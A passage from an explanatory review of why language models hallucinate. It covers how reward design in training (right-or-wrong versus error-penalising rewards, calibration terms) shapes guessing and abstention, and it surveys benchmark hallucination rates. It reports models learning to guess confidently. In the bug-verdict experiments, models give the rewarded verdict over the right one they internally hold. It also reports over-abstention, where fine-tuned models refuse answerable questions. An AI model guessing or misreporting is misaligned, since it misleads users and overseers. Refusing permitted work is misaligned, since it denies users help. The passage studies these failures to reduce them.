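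Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, generalise this to rewards that also give some credit for abstaining. Suppose an attempt has a probability p of being right, the reward for a right answer is r, and the reward for abstaining is b. GRPO then favours answering approximately when p × r is greater than b. With a right-or-wrong reward, b is zero, so GRPO favours answering whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues reach the same conclusion for tests, but here it applies to how training changes the weights.

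Wei and colleagues observed the predicted effect. The table gives averages over their four sets of questions, without search results in the prompt.

| Model | Training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Imitating correct answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 |
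| Qwen2.5 7B | None added | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Imitating correct answers | 21.3 | 78.7 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Right-or-wrong reward | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |

The right-or-wrong reward made both models more accurate, but it nearly eliminated abstention, and wrong answers rose by about 10 points. *KARL* (2026) also reports that binary rewards improved accuracy but eliminated abstention. Training on correct answers to imitate did worse in both of Wei and colleagues' models, probably because none of the examples showed an abstention.

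Wei and colleagues isolated the effect of the reward by also training the same models with one that separated errors from abstentions. Llama's rate of wrong answers was 20.5% under this reward, compared with 63.3% under the right-or-wrong reward. This is direct evidence that the reward caused the difference, at least for models of this size.

The right-or-wrong reward does not always increase errors. When the prompt included search results, it reduced Llama's wrong answers from 54.1% to 47.7%, because the model became much better at finding the answer in the documents. The model still stopped abstaining. The change in total errors depends on how many former abstentions become right answers and how many existing errors training corrects.

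The effect also appears when the training has nothing to do with factual recall. Shi and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then gave them problems with no determinate answer. The trained models refused less often, a loss the researchers call a "hallucination tax". In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, refusals on one set of unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%, although the researchers told the model in every prompt to write "I don't know" if it did not know. When they deleted a condition from a problem about consecutive numbers on a blackboard, the trained model assumed that there were 18 numbers and calculated an answer from that. When they made a tenth of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded refusals on them, the refusal rate on the same set of word problems was 85%.

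Reasoning models often have the same weakness. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises or missing details. On average, two reasoning models abstained 24% less than the models they came from. Their written reasoning sometimes expressed doubt, but they still gave a definite final answer. Both models learned their reasoning by imitating the output of other models, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about rewards. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares reasoning models with their instruction-tuned versions and also attributes weaker abstention to reasoning fine-tuning.

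More direct evidence comes from Tülu 3, an open series of models with a published checkpoint for each stage of post-training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that post-training as a whole made the models abstain more often on most kinds of unanswerable question, but the last stage, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, made them abstain less often. The effect of a stage is therefore hard to predict from its name without details of its data and rewards.

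*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have an internal signal of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. Smaller models asked about invented names show a similar gap between detecting a problem and acting on it. A right-or-wrong reward provides no incentive to close this gap, because it never rewards abstaining.

A reward can also encourage false statements without affecting abstention. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a medical system that looks up evidence before answering. When its developers rewarded only the final answer, its correctness score rose by 0.60 but its factual support score fell by 0.43, as the system retrieved evidence and then ignored it. A combined score of five qualities still rose, which hid the drop in factual support. Adding a reward for faithfulness to the evidence raised factual support from 2.82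 to 4.55, with almost no change in correctness.

Guessing may survive because the checker can reward wrong answers. Software tests can't prove that a program has no bugs, so a reward based on tests will go to a model that calls a buggy program correct whenever the tests miss the bug. Bottman and Oblomkov studied this with small models by rewarding every verdict of "correct" without checking it, but rewarding a verdict of "buggy" only if the model gave an input that made the program fail. When looking for bugs earned too little reward on average, the models learned to call most buggy programs correct. In a parallel experiment with logic problems, the models learned to give the rewarded verdict instead of the right one, but they still held information about the right one, which a simple classifier could recover from their internal activity.

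### How much do benchmark scores contribute?

The main objection to the argument about benchmarks is that a benchmark score is not a training reward, so running a model on GPQA does not change its weights. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing raises scores under binary grading and show that most leading benchmarks grade this way, but they don't measure how much hallucination this causes. A model could have learned to guess entirely from its fine-tuning examples and rewards, in which case it would guess just as much without the benchmarks.

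They reply that developers optimise scores throughout a model's development, including when they select data, architectures and algorithms. Suppose a developer tries two training methods and keeps the one that produces the more accurate model. A method that leads to more guessing has an advantage, even if nobody wanted more guessing. After many such choices, the model may guess a great deal although no single training step rewarded it for doing so.

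Benchmarks and rewards also overlap, which weakens the objection. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that most research on reinforcement learning with checkable answers rewards only correctness, and applies the guessing argument to that reward. If developers train on questions like those in the benchmarks and score them the same way, training creates the same incentive to guess.

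GPT-5-mini is evidence against the strongest form of the reply. OpenAI released it even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini, so accuracy on that test cannot have decided the release. The low score may have mattered little, because developers also weigh other tests, price and users' complaints. And if a model guesses when told to, its developer can add that instruction for benchmarks and lose little or nothing by letting the model abstain elsewhere, provided the people who run the benchmark allow changes to the prompt.

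An experiment could separate the two effects by varying the reward and the selection rule independently. A developer could train twenty versions of one model, ten with a right-or-wrong reward and ten with a reward that penalises errors, varying the data and settings within each group. The developer would then pick the best version in each group twice, once by accuracy and once by a score that deducts points for errors. Comparing the groups would show the effect of the reward, and comparing the two picks within each group would show the effect of selection. Wei and colleagues have done something close to the first comparison on a small scale, but none of the studies described here made the second.

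Developers' records could also show how often a company rejected a version for its lower accuracy even though it made fewer errors. If a major leaderboard began to deduct points for errors, outsiders could check whether later models from companies that compete on it abstained more than models from companies that ignore it. They would need to know whether the companies on the leaderboard had changed their training rewards at the same time, since the new scoring might well prompt them to.

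## What changes when a model is rewarded for saying "I don't know"?

A penalty for errors gives a model an incentive to abstain when it is unsure. The size of the penalty determines how sure the model must be for answering to be worthwhile, so developers can require more certainty where mistakes do more harm. In practice, models trained this way give far fewer wrong answers but also withhold some right ones, and the balance between the two often varies by subject.

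### The answering threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs L points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − L(1 − p) = (1 + L)p − L

This is above zero when p is greater than the answering threshold, t = L/(1 + L). Solving for L gives L = t/(1 − t). The table applies four penalties to an answer that is 60% likely to be right.

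| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Average score for a 60% answer | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(OpenAI's 2025 preprint gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as a penalty for errors. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention t and an error 0, a model should again answer only when p, the probability that its answer is right, is greater than t. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because it is easier to follow.

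### Stating the penalty in the question

Whether a model should give an answer that is 60% likely to be right depends on the penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which put the scoring rules for errors and abstentions in the test questions. If the penalty is hidden, a model that rarely abstains scores best when the penalty is low, and one that abstains often scores best when it is high. Stating the penalty lets a single model do best at every level by adjusting how often it abstains. They want open-rubric versions of the major existing benchmarks rather than another specialised test for hallucination.

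Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would make a method for reducing hallucination look worth adopting. The method gets two answers to the same question from a model, then asks the model whether they agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. They tried it with four frontier models on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each cell in the table shows the score without the method, then with it.

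| Model | Accuracy, scoring unstated | Score at L = 0, stated | Score at L = 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the scoring was not stated, the method lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it also reduced wrong answers, from about 28% of questions to 9% for Gemini and from about 44% to 14% for GPT-5. GPT-5 gave roughly four fewer wrong answers for every right answer it lost.

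When the prompt included the scoring, the method raised every model's score at every penalty, including L = 3 and L = 9. At L = 0, where the models were instructed never to abstain, Kalai and colleagues replaced the agreement check with a prompt to choose the better of the two answers. The small gains there come from having a second attempt rather than from abstaining. Still, they show that a developer could use the second answer without losing accuracy on a test that rewards guessing.

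Stating the penalty in the question also helped when the method was not used. With one point deducted per error, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when the question did not mention scoring and 0.22 when it did. But the models were still not cautious enough, since all four would have scored higher at L = 3 and L = 9 by never answering.

### Models that ignore the penalty

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found even less response to stated penalties. It tested 11 frontier models on school mathematics, medical questions and graduate-level science, with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 points for wrong answers. At 100 points, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more than 99% likely to be right. The models almost never abstained, and their accuracy hardly changed with the penalty.

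*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports the same pattern, with strongly negative scores on Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA at high penalties. Telling models to use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer made a negligible difference. Scores improved when the researchers made that decision for the model by comparing its stated confidence with the threshold. The stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the models did not act on.

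The wording of the rule may explain part of the disagreement. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) notes that in *I-CALM* (2026), which changed only the prompt, abstention depended far more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues stated a reward for abstaining, while *Honesty over Accuracy* stated a penalty for errors. However, a small check by Kalai and colleagues suggested that penalties worked about as well in their setting. The choice of questions may matter more, since models have less reason to abstain on easy mathematics than on SimpleQA. In all the experiments, prompting alone left frontier models answering too often when errors were heavily penalized.

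### Three-way rewards

The training reward can include a penalty for wrong answers. TruthRL, a method by Wei and colleagues, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

In the earlier example of eight responses, with one right answer, three wrong answers and four abstentions, the average reward is now −0.25. Each abstention scores 0.25 above that average, so training makes abstentions more likely, whereas the right-or-wrong reward made them less likely. If the group instead has five right answers, one wrong answer and two abstentions, the average is 0.5 and abstentions become less likely. In general, abstentions become more likely when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group, and less likely when the reverse is true.

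The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions, before and after this training.

| Model | Search results in prompt | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 32.1 → 31.0 | 53.1 → 20.5 | 14.8 → 48.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 37.7 → 44.4 | 54.1 → 18.8 | 8.2 → 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 22.7 → 18.6 | 61.4 → 12.9 | 15.9 → 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 38.6 → 37.6 | 46.5 → 14.6 | 14.9 → 47.8 |

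On average, wrong answers fell by about 32 to 49 percentage points, while right answers fell by at most about 4 and rose in one case. Some individual drops in right answers were larger. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, Qwen without search results went from 7.9% right to 3.6%, although its wrong answers also fell from 76.7% to 5.3%.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while training Llama with search results. With rewards of 1 and −1 for right and wrong answers, giving −0.5 for an abstention sets the threshold at 25%, and giving +0.5 sets it at 75%. On CRAG, the set of questions they used for training, the results were:

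| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% reduced errors by 7.5 points and right answers by 1.1 points. The next increase reduced errors by only 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1 points. Whether the second increase is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does.

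### Rewards for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues reward a model for stating its confidence accurately instead of for abstaining. After each answer, the model gives a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out as 2pq − q². This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. With p = 0.7, a stated confidence of 70% earns 0.49 on average and a stated confidence of 100% earns 0.40.

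The highest average reward is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. This depends on the c term, because with the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect reward by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the squared one, deliberate errors can still be the better choice even with the c term. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would then earn about −0.19 on average, while a deliberate error would earn 0.

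Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions with accompanying documents. For two thirds of the questions, they had removed some or all of the relevant documents. When trained with a right-or-wrong reward, the model answered 63.0% of questions correctly and had an expected calibration error of 37 points. Adding the calibration term to the reward reduced the error to 3 points, with 62.1% of answers correct. Asking the first model to reason about its uncertainty, without retraining it, only reduced the error to 34 points, so almost all of the improvement came from the change in reward.

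This model still answers every question, and a developer has to choose a confidence threshold and hide the answers that fall below it. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two kinds of reward are closely related. If a model abstains whenever its stated confidence is below the threshold, averaging a suitably scaled three-way reward over every threshold from 0 to 1 gives the formula that Damani and colleagues use.

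### One model for every threshold

Wu and colleagues had first tried to train a model to follow any threshold stated in the prompt, but failed. They picked a new threshold at random for each training question and set the penalty to match. The trained model abstained about equally often at every threshold, and it refused too many questions even at a threshold of zero, where it should have answered everything.

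*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a step in GRPO. The usual version subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides the differences by the group's standard deviation. In a group with four wrong answers and four abstentions, a penalty of 1 for wrong answers gives differences of −0.5 and +0.5, and a penalty of 9 gives −4.5 and +4.5. The division turns both pairs into −1 and +1, so the size of the penalty has no effect on training in such groups. It matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, and these were rare.

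He and colleagues removed the division. Large penalties then dominated training and made it unstable, so they gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds. Multiplying every reward at a given threshold by the same positive number does not change which choice is best.

As the threshold stated in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the resulting 4-billion-parameter model's average abstention rate on eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. When it had to answer every question, it got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for a model trained with a right-or-wrong reward. This is good evidence that one model can adjust its caution on request, although its accuracy at the highest threshold was 81%, short of the requested 90%.

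### Training the model or checking its answers

The trained judge described earlier decides which answers to show and leaves the model unchanged. In October 2026, Terven and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning on the same model, Qwen3-14B. They trained the reinforcement learning models at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, then tested every method at 65% and 85%. At threshold t, a right answer scored 1 − t, an error scored −t and an abstention scored 0. The first three columns of figures are for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

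| Method | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in prompt, no training | 45.3 | 34.1 | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement learning version | 21.5 | 6.1 | 0.009 | −0.022 |
| Original model's corrected P(True) | 15.6 | 4.6 | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Trained judge | 26.4 | 4.5 | 0.042 | −0.012 |

Reinforcement learning removed most of the errors but also more than half of the right answers. The trained judge kept more right answers with fewer errors. It also took less computing time, about 2 hours for three training runs compared with 24 hours for twelve reinforcement learning runs.

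The reinforcement learning models had not really learned to follow the threshold. Raising it from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions they answered by only about 2 points, and a control version whose training reward did not depend on the stated threshold showed a similar reduction. Results varied widely between repeated runs, and each run used only 504 questions, so Terven and colleagues do not conclude that reinforcement learning is unsuitable. The later result from He and colleagues suggests that the details of the training matter a lot. For a developer with a small budget, the judge is still the safer choice.

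### Refusing questions the model could answer

The simplest way to avoid errors is to answer nothing, and training can push a model towards this. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses a model that starts by answering nearly everything and loses points on average. Training makes it abstain more on all questions, including those it could answer. As it answers less often, it has fewer chances to learn which answers are worth giving. If it abstains 99% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight responses contain any answer, and a group of eight abstentions has no effect on training. The model can recover in theory, but extremely slowly.

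Training on worked examples can have a similar result. Wei and colleagues tested an older method, R-Tuning, which changes the training answer to "I don't know" for questions the model can't answer. They used it to train Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions, then tested the model on school mathematics. It abstained on 91.3% of the problems and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before training. The model trained with the three-way reward abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

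*DeclineCraft* (2026) measured the loss of accuracy in models fine-tuned to abstain better when answering with the help of retrieved documents. On answerable questions, accuracy was 22.7% for Trust-Align 3B, compared with 49.1% for the model it was fine-tuned from, and 24.5% for Trust-Align 7B, compared with 57.9% for its original. Trust-Align 3B abstained on 395 answerable questions, 43.2% of which its original had answered correctly.

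After fine-tuning, the share of attempted answers that were right rose only from 50.3% to 52.2% for the 3B model and fell slightly for the 7B model. Accuracy should have improved more if the models had mainly withheld their weakest answers. Fine-tuning made them abstain more often on questions that had no answer, but it did not enable them to pick out their likely errors on the rest. The models may do better on the tasks they were trained for, which were somewhat different.

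A lower error rate alone doesn't show whether a model answers more questions correctly or just abstains more often. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore separately counts the wrong answers that training corrects, the right answers that are lost and the wrong answers that become abstentions. In Wei and colleagues' tests of Llama with search results, for example, wrong answers fell by 35.3 points, but only 6.7 points of that became right answers, and the rest became abstentions.

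### New subjects

A model that has learned when to abstain on one subject may misjudge how likely it is to be right on another. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the calibration error was 3 points on questions like those in training but 21 points on six other datasets, still well below the 46 points for a model trained with the right-or-wrong reward.

Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on SimpleQA. Training raised the AUROC of its stated confidence from 0.56 to 0.70, so it became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a skill that transfers between subjects. But the trained model was still far too confident. It answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, and its calibration error of 46 points implies that its stated confidence averaged about 52%.

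Models show the same weakness when they decide directly whether to answer. On SimpleQA Verified, both of He and colleagues' models averaged below zero across the thresholds, so they would have scored better by always abstaining. On NQ-Open, none of Terven and colleagues' methods scored above zero. Obscure facts seem to be the hardest case for abstention training, perhaps because a small model knows so few of them that even occasional guesses lose more points than its right answers gain.

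New labeled examples can partly correct for a change of subject, but not in a general chatbot, whose users may ask about anything.

### Long answers

The threshold also works less well when an answer contains many statements. Suppose a model writes a biography with 20 statements, each with an independent 97% chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. At a threshold of 75%, a model that treated the biography as a single answer would refuse to write it, even though 19 or 20 of the statements would typically be correct.

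Wu and colleagues tried assigning a confidence to each step of a mathematical solution. Deleting a doubtful step would make the solution hard to follow, so they kept every step and highlighted those below a confidence threshold. Because the training data showed only whether the final answer was right, they had to combine the confidences into one figure for the reward.

Multiplying the confidences of individual steps can hide overconfidence. Ten steps at 80% each give 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. That is reasonable for a solution that is probably wrong, but 80% may be much too high for the faulty step. Using the lowest confidence instead encourages the model to identify the weakest step. This raised the AUROC for individual steps from 0.62 to 0.79, compared with 0.74 for multiplication.

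This approach suits mathematics because the final answer shows whether something went wrong along the way. A biography has no final answer to check, and an error about someone's university does not make their birthday wrong. Training on biographies would probably require checking each statement, which is slower and more expensive.

### Unstated thresholds and pressure to answer

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state how certain they want a model to be, so a developer has to choose a default. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking is consistent with any penalty above zero for wrong answers. The right penalty also depends on the question, since an invented meaning for an acronym usually does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift.

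Without a stated threshold, the wording of the conversation can greatly change how often a model abstains. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested models with evidence that neither supported nor contradicted a claim. A confident earlier message from the assistant lowered Gemma's abstention rate by 31.9 points. A user who insisted on the claim raised gpt-oss's rate by 41.3 points, possibly because the user was asking the model to confirm something it could not. Nemotron almost never abstained in any version of the conversation.

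Commercial pressure may also lead developers to set a low threshold. Kalai and colleagues' agreement check would have lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy and made it abstain on about 30% of SimpleQA questions instead of about 1%. The check also requires two answers and a comparison for every question, which adds to the cost.

The effect on customers is less certain. SimpleQA is unusually difficult, so a chatbot using this method would abstain less often in ordinary use. People notice a refusal at once but may never discover an error, which gives companies a reason to prefer answers. But a business that has to check every answer or pay for mistakes may prefer a model that abstains. None of these studies measured whether customers leave when a chatbot says "I don't know" more often, so the strength of the commercial pressure is a matter of judgement.

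## How often do current models hallucinate?

Published hallucination rates for recent models range from about 1% to more than 90%. Much of that spread comes from the tests, which differ in how obscure the questions are and whether the model may search the web. The denominator also varies, and can be all questions, only those the model didn't get right, or the separate claims in a long answer.

In its system card for the GPT-5 family, the test report published with the models, OpenAI gave a hallucination rate as low as about 1% without web search (cited in Fan, Delsad and colleagues, *HalluHard*, 2026). That figure comes from LongFact, a test that asks for long answers about well-documented topics. On the *HalluHard* test, which uses more obscure material and requires a source for every claim, GPT-5's rate was 71.8%.

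### Obscure facts from memory

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, measures factual recall on more than 40 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. Models have to answer without web search. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each error loses one point (L = 1). The leaderboard's "hallucination rate" is the wrong-when-not-right rate, with partly correct answers included in the denominator.

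When Artificial Analysis launched its AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025, only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones, and the best of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8. By August 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a top score of 43, for Claude Fable 5. In December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with 67. The improvement is probably larger than the rise in scores, because the October update to version 1.1 lowered most models' scores by removing questions that had become too easy.

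The table breaks down the results of three models. Artificial Analysis published GPT-5.5's accuracy in April 2026, and arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) quotes the wrong-when-not-right rates of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 from the June leaderboard. The other figures are calculated and approximate, especially for Fable 5, because they combine its June rate with its August score.

| Model | Question set | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Unanswered or partly right (%) | Wrong-when-not-right (%) | Net score |
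|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Original | 61 | 18 | 20 | 48 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57 | 67 |

In April, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on the leaderboard. It also tried to answer almost every question, so it gave wrong answers to 86% of the questions it didn't get right. It answered about 37% of all questions incorrectly, and only about 6% went unanswered or got a partial answer.

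The leaderboard's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, this rate rose from 48% to about 57%, while wrong answers fell from about 18% of all questions to 12%. The newer model gives fewer false answers on a harder set of questions, but it would look less reliable to someone who saw only the hallucination rate.

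Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate in December, at 4%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right, so the share among all questions is smaller. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) confuses the two, but it also reports that the model got at least 45% of the questions right. Wrong answers therefore make up at most 4.2% of the remaining 55%, or 2.3% of all questions. The model's accuracy can't be much above 66%, or its net score would have put it in the top three. It therefore leaves roughly a third or more of the questions without a full answer, compared with about 9% for Fable 5.2.

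Which model is better depends on how much an error matters. If each error loses one point, Fable 5.2 scores higher. If each error loses nine, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, while Gemini 4 Carbon would score at least 45 − 9 × 2.3, or about 24. Gemini 4 Carbon moves ahead at a penalty between 1 and 4 points, assuming that neither model changes how often it abstains.

Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private. The 86 models it had tested when version 1.1 launched scored almost the same on both parts, with an average difference of 0.2 points, so training on the published questions doesn't explain the high scores. The benchmark is one of nine that the company uses to rank models overall, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Kalai and colleagues complained that leading leaderboards reward guessing, but this is at least one prominent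 ranking where guessing may not help.

### Long answers with sources

Most people use chatbots for more than short questions with a single right answer. Fan and colleagues assembled 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model read each conversation and asked two follow-up questions, so the tested models gave three answers per conversation. Except in programming conversations, they had to cite a source for each factual claim.

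For law, research and medicine, an automated judge took up to five claims from each answer, looked for the cited source and, where necessary, read its full text. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source didn't exist, its details were wrong, or it didn't support the claim. The rate is the share of checked claims that failed. In programming, a whole answer counted as a hallucination if it contained at least one non-existent package, function or argument, so the coding rates are shares of answers rather than claims. The averages combine both kinds of rate.

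| Model | Law (%) | Medicine (%) | Research (%) | Coding (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 46.4 | 72.7 | 79.4 | 36.8 | 58.8 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and search | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
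| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 85.9 | 84.1 | 31.7 | 61.9 |

These rates are much higher than the share of false statements in the answers, because even a true statement counts as a hallucination here if the wrong source is attached. The judge also makes mistakes. Two human annotators checked whether the sources supported a sample of more than 120 claims about research papers. The judge agreed with their joint verdict 87.9% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

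In the three subjects with citations, the hallucination rate tended to rise as the conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer came up again later. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own earlier mistakes, which stay in the prompt as context. In programming, the rate fell, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower. For example, a user might first ask for a whole program and then ask how to fix a single function.

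Fan and colleagues ran a separate test with 350 short questions. Models abstained fairly often when asked about invented artworks and papers, but did worse on obscure real ones, such as a paper with fewer than 50 citations, which a model may have partly stored. Tests that use only made-up names may therefore make models look more cautious than they are.

### Invented references and easy questions

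Some well-known kinds of hallucination have become much rarer. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 widely cited studies of language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding "expired" if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026. They found that 44% of the findings had expired and another 34% had weakened.

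One of the expired findings is from 2023, when Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to newer models and found that several, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, rarely invented a citation, though some others still did. A finding can count as expired with a fifth of the original error rate remaining, which here would be 11% of citations. The findings on invented package names and on hallucinations in niche subjects had weakened but not expired.

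This result is consistent with the high rates for research questions in HalluHard. Half of those questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations, whereas a model writing a general literature review can cite works it recalls well. The models in HalluHard are also older, and most of their failures there did not involve an invented reference, as the results with web search show.

Recent models also sometimes get easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, has 544 questions in groups of four closely related ones. In one, the model sees a picture and has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. They passed every group when a success in any of several attempts was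 enough, but 85.8% of groups on average when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and related questions. GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%, as Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

The exam shows that a model able to answer a question can still get it wrong on some attempts. It is less useful for estimating how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if any of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This excluded the many easy questions that all five answered correctly every time. Most of the errors also have little to do with missing facts, since 73% of wrong answers involved misreading an image.

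### Do larger models fabricate less?

Larger models usually give fewer false answers than smaller ones in the same family. In HalluHard, the average hallucination rate without search was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. It was 79.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 65.6% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60.0% for Opus 4.5. Developers don't publish the sizes of these models, and the models may also differ in training, so size may not explain the whole difference. But the pattern fits the evidence that larger models store more facts.

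The wrong-when-not-right rate doesn't follow size in this way. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. In December, LFM3-1.7B came third with 8%. Whatever its accuracy, it therefore gives wrong answers to at most 8% of all the questions, while Claude Fable 5.2 does so on 12%. LFM3-1.7B presumably abstains on most of the rest, because a model of that size can't store many obscure facts.

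Among large open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had a hallucination rate of 94% in June, and GLM-5.2, with 753 billion, had 28%. Models from different developers differ in training as well as size, so figures like these can't show that size kept the largest models from learning to say "I don't know", which is how arrowtsx.dev interprets them. Claude Opus 4.8, which the blog also estimates to have more than a trillion parameters, had a rate of only 36%.

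A larger model knows more, so there are fewer questions on which it might guess. How it responds when it doesn't know the answer seems to depend mainly on post-training. In the experiments with Llama and Qwen described earlier, changing only the reward greatly changed the rate of wrong answers.

### Does more reasoning help?

Turning reasoning on often reduces hallucination, but further reasoning adds little. Fan and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two models answering legal questions without search.

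| Model | Reasoning effort | Claims that failed (%) | Claims checked | Different sources cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4 | 1,267 | 647 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8 | 1,449 | 798 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5 | 1,472 | 882 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7 | 1,477 | 920 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2 | 1,184 | 734 |
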